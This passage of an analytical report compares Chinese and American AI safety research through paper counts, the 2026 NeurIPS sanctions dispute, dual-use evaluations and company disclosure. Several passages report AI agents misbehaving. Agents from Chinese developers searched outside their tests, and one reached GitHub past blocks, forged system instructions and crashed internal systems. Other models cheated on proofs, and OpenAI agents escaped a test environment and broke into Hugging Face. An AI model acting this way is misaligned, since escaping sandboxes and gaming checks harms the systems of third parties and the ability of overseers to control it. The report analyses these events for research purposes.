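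The article on the Taiwanese site instead describes researchers at Chinese laboratories as pragmatists who concentrate on technical results and engineering while their counterparts in Silicon Valley get caught up in philosophical arguments about AI safety. This might help explain why China's safety share is low, but not why it doubled, unless many of the new safety papers were themselves pragmatic engineering.

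### The 2026 dispute over NeurIPS

A rule change at a single conference can affect publication counts within months. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS released a handbook on 23 March 2026 that tied submissions to compliance with American sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database of sanctioned organisations, which included Huawei, SenseTime and other Chinese technology companies. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, described the new rule as an expansion of NeurIPS's existing restrictions.

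Chinese professional bodies reacted within days. On 25 March the CCF called on computer scientists to refuse to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list, according to *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* on the Hong Kong news site HK01. The next day the Chinese Association of Automation announced that it would remove NeurIPS from its own list. Some researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no ties to a sanctioned institution, refused to review papers that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

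NeurIPS reversed the rule on 27 March and apologised. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had meant to apply a narrower list aimed at groups such as terrorists and drug traffickers. Its current handbook refers authors to US State Department guidelines.

The boycott continued after the reversal. Also on 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the 2026 conference and redirected its support to other events. According to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, CAST also refused to recognise papers from that conference as representative works in its evaluations. The Wire China found in April that CAST still held this position. One Chinese scientist told the publication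 that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

These penalties show how much influence official lists and evaluations still have six years after the ministries' reform. Representative works were supposed to free researchers from counting papers, yet CAST could use them to pressure researchers over where they published. The Wire China's interviews took place before the submission deadline in May, so they are evidence of what people intended but don't establish that Chinese submissions fell.

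Suppose a group in Hangzhou wrote a paper on tricking chatbots into giving dangerous advice and decided not to submit it to NeurIPS. If the group published it in English at another conference, ETO would probably still count it, but a count limited to a few leading conferences might not include it. If the group chose a Chinese conference and provided no English title or abstract, ETO would miss it too. The research and the group's reasons for doing it would be the same in each case.

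A boycott that kept away the same proportion of safety papers as of other Chinese papers would reduce the number of Chinese safety papers at NeurIPS but not their share of the Chinese papers there. But researchers faced different pressures. One who was still undecided in April told The Wire China that his co-authors came from different regions, institutions and companies and had different constraints. If safety researchers have more foreign co-authors than other AI researchers, the boycott could also change the share of safety papers.

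The longer-term effect may be larger. CAST and other national bodies have asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could compete better with foreign conferences. If Chinese researchers publish more at home and in Chinese, ETO will count less of their work.

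## Is research on robustness and evaluation a sign of concern about safety?

ETO's definition of AI safety research includes robustness research and safety evaluation, but people do this work for reasons that may have little to do with the risks of AI. The work is dual-use, meaning it serves both safety and another purpose, such as product quality, content control or military reliability.

CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* describes robustness research as the study of AI systems that seem to work well in general but fail in certain circumstances. A typical study alters a working system's inputs in a defined way and measures how far its performance drops. The researchers may then modify the system and repeat the test. If they succeed, they have shown that the system withstands this kind of disturbance better than before, but not how it would cope with disturbances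 they didn't try or whether its intended use is harmless. For example, making a targeting system more robust makes it a more reliable weapon.

A safety evaluation tests a model for harmful behaviour or dangerous capabilities, but its result also depends on the scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows this with R-Judge, a test that asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and decide which are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of the model's warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe records that it catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1+π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so that program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

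### Four motives for the same paper

The same study can appeal to a shop, a censor, an army and someone who fears a catastrophe.

| Motive | Reason to study robustness | Reason to run a safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | Customers leave if a system fails in unusual conditions | False or offensive answers cost a company business |
| Control of political content | Users keep finding ways round a filter | A regulator wants to know whether a model gives forbidden answers |
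| Military or cyber security | An enemy will try to deceive or corrupt the system | Defenders and attackers both want to know what a model can break into |
| Fear of severe harm | A safeguard against weapons misuse is no use if people can easily defeat it | A developer needs warning before a model can cause a disaster |

Product reliability is close to the centre of ETO's definition, which starts from the gap between how a system performs in the laboratory and in real use. ETO tried to keep out ordinary engineering by excluding papers on making AI more accurate in general and treating papers that stress gains on standard tests as less likely to qualify. But a paper on why a delivery robot fails in snow would probably still qualify.

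Tests by CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, show that an evaluation's content can change greatly while its name stays the same. According to ChinAI, CAICT's AI safety benchmark of April 2024 included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, which is when a model presents false statements as fact. All fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10% in the results that CAICT cited in its 2025 safety report. Every company that sells a chatbot has a commercial reason to care about hallucination, whether or not it is concerned about AI that seeks power.

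According to AI Safety in China, CAICT has observed that Chinese safety evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab, tests for both standard kinds of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. American tests also have local content. CrowS-Pairs, a widely used bias test, tests for American stereotypes in nine categories taken from a US government agency that enforces employment law.

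ETO's rules don't fully separate content control from safety. They exclude the use of AI to solve problems in other fields, such as crime prevention, so a paper on a program that finds banned posts shouldn't count. But a paper on making that program harder to fool might well count, because it concerns the robustness of an AI system.

Military and cyber motives are just as hard to separate from safety. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government called for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" of AI. That same month, CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models, in which non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models' developers could learn from that figure that their safeguards are weak, but an attacker could also use it to estimate the chance of success. According to AI Safety in China, Tsinghua University and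 the technology company Ant Group published a security framework for the AI agent OpenClaw in 2026. Anyone who runs an agent on a company network would want such a framework, whether or not they worried about AI escaping human control.

Some Chinese work is harder to explain without a fear of severe harm. SALAD-Bench, also from Shanghai AI Lab, includes questions on biological and chemical harms and the management of critical infrastructure. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese papers on agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety, or that disguise misaligned actions as legitimate. A business would want to know about the first fault, since such an agent can wreck a customer's files. The second is closer to what people worried about losing control of AI have long feared, so a paper on it is better evidence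 of concern than one on hallucination.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese term for AI safety, *anquan* (安全), doesn't separate these motives either, since it also covers security, including "content security", or control of political material. Specialists writing in English usually use "safety" for preventing an AI system from causing harm and "security" for protecting the system from attack or theft. *The State of AI Safety in China* translates the term as "AI safety/security" where the meaning is ambiguous. An official who promises more work on AI *anquan* may mean preventing engineered diseases, protecting model files from theft, or blocking banned political speech.

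All of these appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, put the number of risks in it at nearly thirty. "Information content risks" stand beside the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over advanced systems. The official English version translates *anquan* as "safety" throughout, so English readers can't tell from the word which meaning applies. (A version 3.0 followed in September 2026.)

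The framework isn't binding, and the order in which it lists risks doesn't show which ones the government would act on. Sheehan and Singer find that the main motive for the rules that do bind companies has been control of politically sensitive content, with data privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as secondary concerns. They see the new attention to weapons and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks, but they don't expect it to displace content control. A digital rights report by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, HRIC (2026), also cites research that found political requirements have increasingly entered China's technical standards for generative AI.

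The ambiguity of *anquan* affects publication counts because funders and institutions can support *anquan* research without specifying whether they mean safety or security. By 2024 several influential Chinese industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI *anquan*, and Concordia found that these dealt mainly with content and data security. If the associations' members publish in English, they must pick "safety" or "security" for the title. ETO's classifier was trained partly using keywords, so that choice could determine whether a paper is counted, though it is unclear how often it does.

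### What the counted papers are about

ETO's data only partly show which subjects make up the totals. The clusters ETO picked out in research up to 2022 included data poisoning, fairness, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, explainable machine learning and gender bias. ETO chose them for prominence and growth and didn't rank them by size, so they may not be the largest subjects in the field. The research also predates most work on chatbots.

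Researchers can work on any of these subjects without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. A bank may want to know why its system refused a loan, and a carmaker may want a system that detects when a road is unlike anything in its training data. Research on both problems would help prevent harm, which is why ETO includes it. But readers who associate "AI safety" with rogue superintelligence would be surprised by much of what ETO counts.

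Counting research on "trustworthy AI" instead of "AI safety" gives a similar total but covers different subjects. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* found 18 clusters of trustworthy AI research with 29,858 articles over five years, nearly the same as ETO's estimate for AI safety at the time. Privacy was one of the most common subjects in those clusters, but ETO's definition of AI safety excludes most privacy research. An analyst could choose either label in good faith, and the choice would change which subjects countries are compared on.

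The papers in Concordia AI's database are closer to what people usually fear from advanced AI. In the 2024 edition, alignment was the most common subject, and many papers covered robustness. Evaluations had begun to cover power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse as well as the older subjects of offensive language, bias and content security. The database is now several times larger, so the proportions may have changed.

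Even this narrower set contains dual-use work. Several of the Chinese alignment papers dealt with making a trained model forget something. The same technique could remove instructions for making a weapon, a customer's home address or an account of a forbidden political event. Others dealt with watermarking, which marks text as AI-generated. This helps to combat fraud and to comply with China's standards for labelling such content.

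### How the definition changes the comparison

Broad definitions of safety research raise the American paper count as well as the Chinese one, though they are often said to favor China because they include content control and product engineering. *Whose fairness?*, the 2026 study of AI bias research, found that in this one branch of the field American researchers were first authors on 48.7% of 692 papers. In general fairness, which supplies definitions and methods for the rest of bias research, they were first authors on 58.3% of papers and Chinese researchers on only 1.3%.

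The 319 papers on general fairness are almost half of the set, so leaving them out greatly changes the comparison. The table counts the papers again by the first author's country. The figures in its lower two rows are calculated from the percentages that *Whose fairness?* gives for each subject.

| Definition | Papers | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI bias research | 692 | 337 | 51 | 6.6 to 1 |
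| Without general fairness | 373 | about 151 | about 47 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Without general fairness or health | 258 | about 99 | about 42 | 2.4 to 1 |

The last row covers language models, recommender systems and methods based on networks of linked data. Someone who sees bias as a technical fault in particular kinds of software might prefer that definition, while someone interested in justice would object that it leaves out the foundations of the subject. The American lead is almost three times as large under one definition as under the other, although the papers and their authors are the same.

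The set may favour the United States, because it draws on international databases and adds the proceedings of one conference on fairness. American interest in fairness may also owe something to American law and history, just as Chinese interest in content owes something to Chinese politics. Google contributed to more of the general-fairness papers than any other institution, and a company can study bias because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity.

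Bias research is only one part of ETO's total, so removing it would have a smaller effect. Suppose a fifth of the 11,829 American safety papers in ETO's table dealt with bias, and American papers on bias outnumbered Chinese ones by 389 to 60, the ratio in *Whose fairness?* when it counts every author. Without the bias papers, the American lead would fall from 1.7:1 to about 1.5:1. The fifth is only an assumption, but removing any other share would also reduce the lead.

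Other exclusions would have the opposite effect. Leaving out research on political content would presumably lower China's count more than America's. Counting only evaluations of frontier risks might also favour the United States, where such work is far more developed, according to AI Frontiers. Which country benefits from a narrow definition therefore depends on which subjects it removes.

### "Safetywashing" and the replies to it

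In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a group led by the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, asked whether tests presented as measures of safety measured anything besides general ability. They used "safetywashing" to mean passing off work as safety research when it does little for safety in particular.

They rescaled the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, so that each test had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. This score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety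 test, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly adds little distinct information. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. In this selection of their results, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
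|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Coping with deliberately difficult language questions | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
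| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the tests were closely tied to general ability. A company could improve its results on these by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Older robustness tests built from altered or difficult text mostly tracked general ability, while tests of resistance to jailbreaks did not. The word "robustness" in a paper's title is therefore a poor guide to whether the work improves safety beyond what a larger model would.

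Ren and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary AI research gets labeled as safety research. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. All three can inflate a national count, in the United States as much as in China. But we can't tell from a correlation between scores why anyone wrote a paper. A researcher who is frightened of deceptive AI may design a test whose scores correlate with general ability, and a company may work on jailbreaks only to avoid embarrassment.

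The study covered models available at the time, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and later results are more mixed. Wang and colleagues ran four tests of AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. On R-Judge, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when the score rewarded both catching unsafe records and passing safe ones, but 0.16 when it rewarded only passing safe ones. Whether the test appears to measure ability or something else can therefore depend on the scoring. Small samples can also mislead, since the second correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models.

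*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests. Tests of the same ability ranked models similarly, but tests of refusal, of detecting unsafe content or of bias often disagreed with others under the same heading. Such tests can disagree without being bad, because a concept such as bias may have several independent parts. Two evaluation papers in the same database category may therefore have little in common.

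A third reply is that a safety test should assess a model's potential to cause harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes this argument, and adds that GPT-5 might rightly score worse than the far weaker GPT-2, which couldn't help anyone design a weapon. On this view, test scores may be strongly linked to ability because ability is part of the risk. Ren and colleagues would agree about weapons, where they found strongly negative correlations between ability and safety scores. They objected to tests that reward a company for building a more powerful model.

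### Does the motive matter?

A safety method can protect people whatever the reasons for developing it. If a team finds a way to stop a medical chatbot from obeying instructions hidden in a document, patients are safer whether the team was worried about a lawsuit, a hostile government or human extinction. Once the team publishes the method, companies in other countries can use it too. Someone who wants to know how much useful safety research China produces can therefore ignore motives and check whether the methods work.

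The Chinese state's wish for control also overlaps with the aims of people who fear losing control of AI. Framework 2.0 recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the party fears AI escaping human control partly because it would then escape the party's control too. That motive is selfish, but it may guide a government that wants to stay in power more reliably than a general concern for humanity would. Companies that already filter political material also have some of the skills needed to follow the framework's advice to keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data.

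Research on robustness and evaluation overlaps only partly with concern about safety, because a controllable system serves whoever controls it. A model that always obeys the state poses less risk of an AI takeover but is more useful for surveillance or war. Motives also help predict what an organisation will do when safety becomes expensive. A company that studies hallucination to please its customers can stop once they are satisfied, and it has no commercial reason to withhold a profitable model because of a danger no customer has noticed.

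## How much safety work do AI companies leave unpublished?

Companies can test models without publishing the results, so a publication count may understate their safety work. The count may also overstate that work, because universities and state laboratories can write most of a country's safety papers while its leading developers do little. Both distortions occur in China and the United States.

### What Chinese developers disclose

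In autumn 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, searched for published safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express published Reuters' report on the findings.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
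|---|---|---|
| A safety result tied to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 9 releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. The remaining 13 of the 857 presumably came with some disclosure that did not meet SemiAnalysis's definition.

That definition was strict. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to attacks on a model's safeguards. A general claim that a company had tested its model didn't count, and SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a developer released a model in ten sizes and published a careful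 safety report on the largest, the other nine would count as having no result. The 857 releases also include 116 research models, which few members of the public would use. The share of major launches that came with safety results could therefore be a good deal higher than 3.6%. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank the companies, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

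SemiAnalysis could not see companies' private tests. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but that statement doesn't include results for any particular model. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its study can't show that Chinese companies are more secretive than American ones.

Concordia AI's 2025 review counted companies instead of releases. According to ZDNet Korea, it found that nine of 13 leading Chinese developers had published technical reports and three had included specific safety results. Those three are 23% of the companies, a much higher share than the 3.6% of releases, but a company needed only one set of results to qualify.

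The two reviews had more similar findings on severe risks. Concordia found no published results on misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or on loss of control. More than a year later, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, though some may have published tests on one or two. Chinese output of frontier safety papers more than doubled over the period of Concordia's review. Anyone who judged the companies by that rise would have been badly misled about their disclosure, and possibly about their testing.

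### Tests that produce no paper

Some testing is compulsory. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public must register it with the government. According to Concordia AI, the developer must put the model through a safety and security assessment, with a bank of questions on risks listed by a national standards committee, and let internet regulators try the model before launch. Provincial and national authorities must then both approve it.

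Companies registered 238 systems in 2024, which brought the total to 302. Concordia counted about 18 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety that year, or roughly 216 in all. So Chinese companies probably completed more compulsory assessments in 2024 than Chinese researchers wrote frontier safety papers, and the companies did not have to publish the results. Some of the 813 releases in the last row of SemiAnalysis's table have almost certainly been through these assessments.

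Most of this unpublished work, however, concerns different risks from those in frontier safety papers. The committee's list focuses on domestic concerns such as political content, though it also includes deception, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks as long-term risks. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

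CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, publishes test results but usually doesn't name the models. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. That November, CAICT wrote in its report that one Chinese reasoning model released that year produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to induce it. The company presumably knows which model this was, but its customers can't tell. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 model in a joint test with Ant Group, which found sensitive material in 6% of the model's reasoning.

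Even published tests are easy to miss. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI and has followed CAICT's benchmark since 2024, concluded that its scope had shrunk and that it now dealt largely with hallucination. He later found that he had overlooked its detailed tests of coding models. SemiAnalysis could have made the same kind of mistake in its search, which covered nine companies and almost six years, so disclosures may exist where it found none.

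Companies also learn about risks from accidents during training. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed the technical papers Chinese developers published in 2026. Xiaomi, Z.AI and DeepSeek all reported agents that used network access to look for answers outside a test. DeepSeek gave the most detail. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the company had blocked other routes, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. MiniMax described models that cheated on mathematical proofs but did not say whether they had tried to leave their test environments. None of the papers reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming another organisation's systems.

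These disclosures are useful to anyone who works on controlling agents, but they appear in papers about building stronger models, which a count of safety papers may not include. They are also not a reliable record of accidents. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Z.AI kept a public list of software weaknesses that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but has since removed it and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

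Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations with people in the Chinese industry, found that frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. That would help explain why so much testing leads to so few papers, since a company that tests to satisfy a regulator is done once the regulator approves. ByteDance's new safety department could likewise do a lot of testing without adding to any publication count.

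### Who writes the papers about company models?

Researchers outside the companies that develop frontier models wrote some of the most relevant Chinese papers about them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, assesses models for cyberattack skills, manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Chinese developers have published little on similar subjects. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. Such work raises China's publication count whether or not the developer helped with it or changed anything afterwards.

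Concordia's list of research groups also shows that companies have played a small part. It includes any group with a researcher who had a leading role in at least three frontier safety papers. Between May 2024 and the end of that year, the list grew from 11 groups to 24, and the number of company laboratories on it rose from two to five. Private companies were becoming more involved, but university groups accounted for most of the growth.

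In Britain and the United States, government institutes test frontier models themselves. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions whose main function is to represent the country abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association did not appear to be set up for independent testing. That leaves more of the testing to bodies such as Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, and to the developers.

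### Did peer review bring DeepSeek's tests to light?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a paper about it in *Nature* that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

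The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) adds a safety report of about eleven pages. The report describes DeepSeek's risk control system and covers standard safety tests, the company's own test set, performance in different languages, and attempts to bypass the safeguards.

In the main text, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that an attacker could get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning could make those plans more workable. They rate R1's safety as moderate on its own, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior with DeepSeek's risk control system. But anyone can download R1 and run it without that system. People who do so get only the moderate level of safety unless they add their own controls, and they can also retrain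 the model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

Peer review clearly brought information into the open, but it is less clear whether DeepSeek had already done the work behind it. The company's own test set suggests that it had been testing privately, but it could have built the set, or run some of the tests, after the reviewers asked. To show that the tests informed its decision to release R1, DeepSeek would need evidence that it ran them before January 2025. By SemiAnalysis's definition, results published eight months after a launch count as disclosure but not as disclosure at launch.

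A reviewer can also assess only the tests a company chooses to submit. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on the *Nature* paper, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that it was entirely static. Fixed questions can't simulate attackers who keep changing their methods.

The experience doesn't seem to have changed DeepSeek's practice. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the LessWrong forum, states that the company did no documented safety testing before it released its later V3.2 model for download. Here too, the company may have tested the model privately. Journals are too slow for reporting such tests anyway, because a developer may have released several newer models by the time a review ends.

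The *Nature* paper might not add to a count of safety research either. Its title and abstract are about teaching a model to reason and don't mention safety, so a classifier that relies on them would probably put the paper under another branch of AI and leave the eleven pages uncounted.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from ETO's ranking

ETO also ranks companies by the number of safety articles they contributed to between 2019 and 2024. Microsoft contributed to 326, IBM to 241, Tencent to 162, Alibaba to 125 and Meta to 124. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, is eighth with 93, and Baidu is tenth with 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, although both develop some of the most capable models and employ well-known safety researchers.

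Bosch ranks where it does because ETO defines safety research so broadly that work on making driver-assistance systems reliable can count. A company can publish many such papers without training a frontier model.

System cards partly explain the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer publishes a system card alongside a model to describe the model's tests, known risks and safeguards. The card may be hundreds of pages long and contain more about severe risks than a dozen ordinary papers, but a developer usually issues only one for each major model. A company needed about 13 articles a year to match Baidu's total, and system cards alone would have added a handful at most.

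Research posted on company websites probably accounts for more. Anthropic, for instance, has published much of its research on how models work internally on its own site instead of in journals. ETO does not explain whether it covers such papers. It may also hold papers by either company without attributing them to that company, because some articles lack affiliation data.

A company's age and size also affect how much it publishes. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it would have needed about 19 articles a year to reach 76 by the end of 2024. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, had even less time. IBM and Microsoft had large research divisions long before then, with staff who publish on many subjects. ETO's published table stops at tenth place, so it doesn't show how close any of the younger companies came.

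### What American companies keep back

A system card is not a complete record of a company's tests. The developer decides what to test, when to stop and which results to publish, and readers have no way to check what it left out. Some omissions are sensible, since a full account of how testers got help with a biological weapon could help someone trying to make one. But a company can give the same reason for omitting a merely embarrassing result. Reuters noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety reports or cards for some major launches. If someone applied SemiAnalysis's method to every size and version of every American model, the result would surely be well below 100%.

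American companies aren't always the first to disclose their own accidents, either. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI published its own account. Colville points out that no comprehensive federal law required OpenAI to publish one. He credits OpenAI and Anthropic with disclosing several incidents anyway, and doubts that a Chinese company or its victim would be as free to do so.

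The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades American and Chinese companies on the same criteria, using evidence up to November 2025. Even the best performers lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that none of the eight companies earned a B. Anthropic came first, narrowly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received grades in the D range, and none had published a safety framework, a document explaining how a developer will manage severe risks.

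The index partly measures disclosure, because sharing information is one of its criteria and a company gets no credit for a framework it keeps private. It would therefore underrate a developer that tested carefully but published nothing about it. The reviewers did commend Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, which on some points set stricter minimum requirements than Western competitors face.

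### How much of the count comes from leading developers?

ETO's ranking implies that OpenAI and Anthropic have at most 76 credited articles each, because with more, either would have displaced Baidu. Together they account for at most 152 of the 11,829 American papers, or 1.3%, so either company could stop all its safety research without visibly changing the American total.

The same calculation works for the nine developers that SemiAnalysis studied. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu contributed to 363 articles between them. If each of the other six had 76, the nine would account for 819 of China's 6,772 papers, or 12%. The true figure must be lower, because several of the companies were founded only a year or two before the data end and some articles have authors from more than one company. At least 88% of the papers therefore come from people outside the companies that build China's leading models.

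Companies also rank differently by papers than by safety practice. Alibaba is sixth in ETO's table, one article ahead of Meta, but its cloud business received the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic received the highest grade and doesn't appear in ETO's top ten. These cases show that a company can do well on one measure and badly on the other. They don't establish that publishing and good practice are unrelated, because two companies are too few and ETO's data end almost a year before the index's.

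OpenAI and Anthropic barely show up in publication counts, but they may account for much of the difference in safety between American and Chinese models. According to an episode of Cognitive Revolution, the American lead largely disappears without them. The episode cites Concordia's comparison of 47 frontier models and tests by the safety research organisation FAR.AI of how easily people can get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did best in both. FAR.AI found Google's and xAI's models easier to break, and Chinese models easier still.

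If that is right, the American leads in safety papers and in model safety have largely different sources. The papers come mostly from universities and from companies with long-established research divisions, while the safer models come from two developers that wrote at most one in every 78 of those papers. A national count can show that a developer has skilled researchers nearby and published methods to draw on. Finding out whether it uses them requires examining the tests it ran on a particular model before release and what it did when the results were bad.

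## Have money and researchers moved towards safety in China?

The best argument for treating publication counts as a sign of commitment is that papers need people and money. A student can write one paper on chatbot safety out of curiosity, using spare computing time. But according to Cognitive Revolution, Chinese researchers were writing 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier AI safety by mid-2026, up from about seven a month in 2023. That much work needs supervisors, student funding and computers that could have gone to other research. If the rise lasts, it should show up in jobs and budgets. A count backed by such evidence would show that somebody had put resources into safety research, which is much closer to commitment than a total alone.

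### Counting research groups

Concordia AI's list of key research groups is the most direct evidence about researchers. To be listed, a group needed a researcher who had led at least three papers. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia counted each paper's last two or three authors as its leaders.

| Date of list | Key groups | Rule for inclusion | Frontier safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
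| October 2023 | 13 | Looser than in 2024 | About 7 a month in 2023 |
| May 2024 | 11 | A senior researcher with three papers | Nearly 15 a month over six months |
| December 2024 | 24 | A senior researcher with three papers | About 18 a month in 2024 |
| July 2026 | 28 | Unclear | 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026 |

Concordia's list shrank from 13 groups to 11 because of the stricter rule. Concordia dropped five groups that had published too little since 2023, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four. It still believed that more groups were becoming interested in safety.

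The list then more than doubled between May and December 2024, while the number of papers a month held steady. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers might be making frontier safety their main subject. A simpler explanation could be that the database kept growing. Going by the monthly averages, it held roughly 130 papers in May and 270 in December. If Concordia applied its rule to all of them, a professor who supervised two safety papers a year would have had two by May and three by December, and would have joined the list without changing her work.

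Concordia reportedly found in its 2025 report that the number of groups had tripled, but this is unconfirmed. Tripling the 11 groups of May 2024 would give 33, more than the 28 that EconoTimes gives from the 2026 report. If both figures are right, either some groups dropped off the list or Concordia changed its rule again.

The rule for listing groups probably changed. The 2026 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, and at the monthly rates Concordia found around that time, Chinese researchers must have written more than 500 frontier safety papers in that period. In 2024, about 130 papers were enough to put 11 groups on the list. Under the same rule, four times as many papers should have produced far more than 28 groups, unless hundreds of them came from people who each supervised only one or two. The four lists therefore don't form a series that can be used to calculate a growth rate.

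Each list is still useful by itself. For example, 20 of the 28 groups on the 2026 list are at universities, so most of the senior people in the field are professors.

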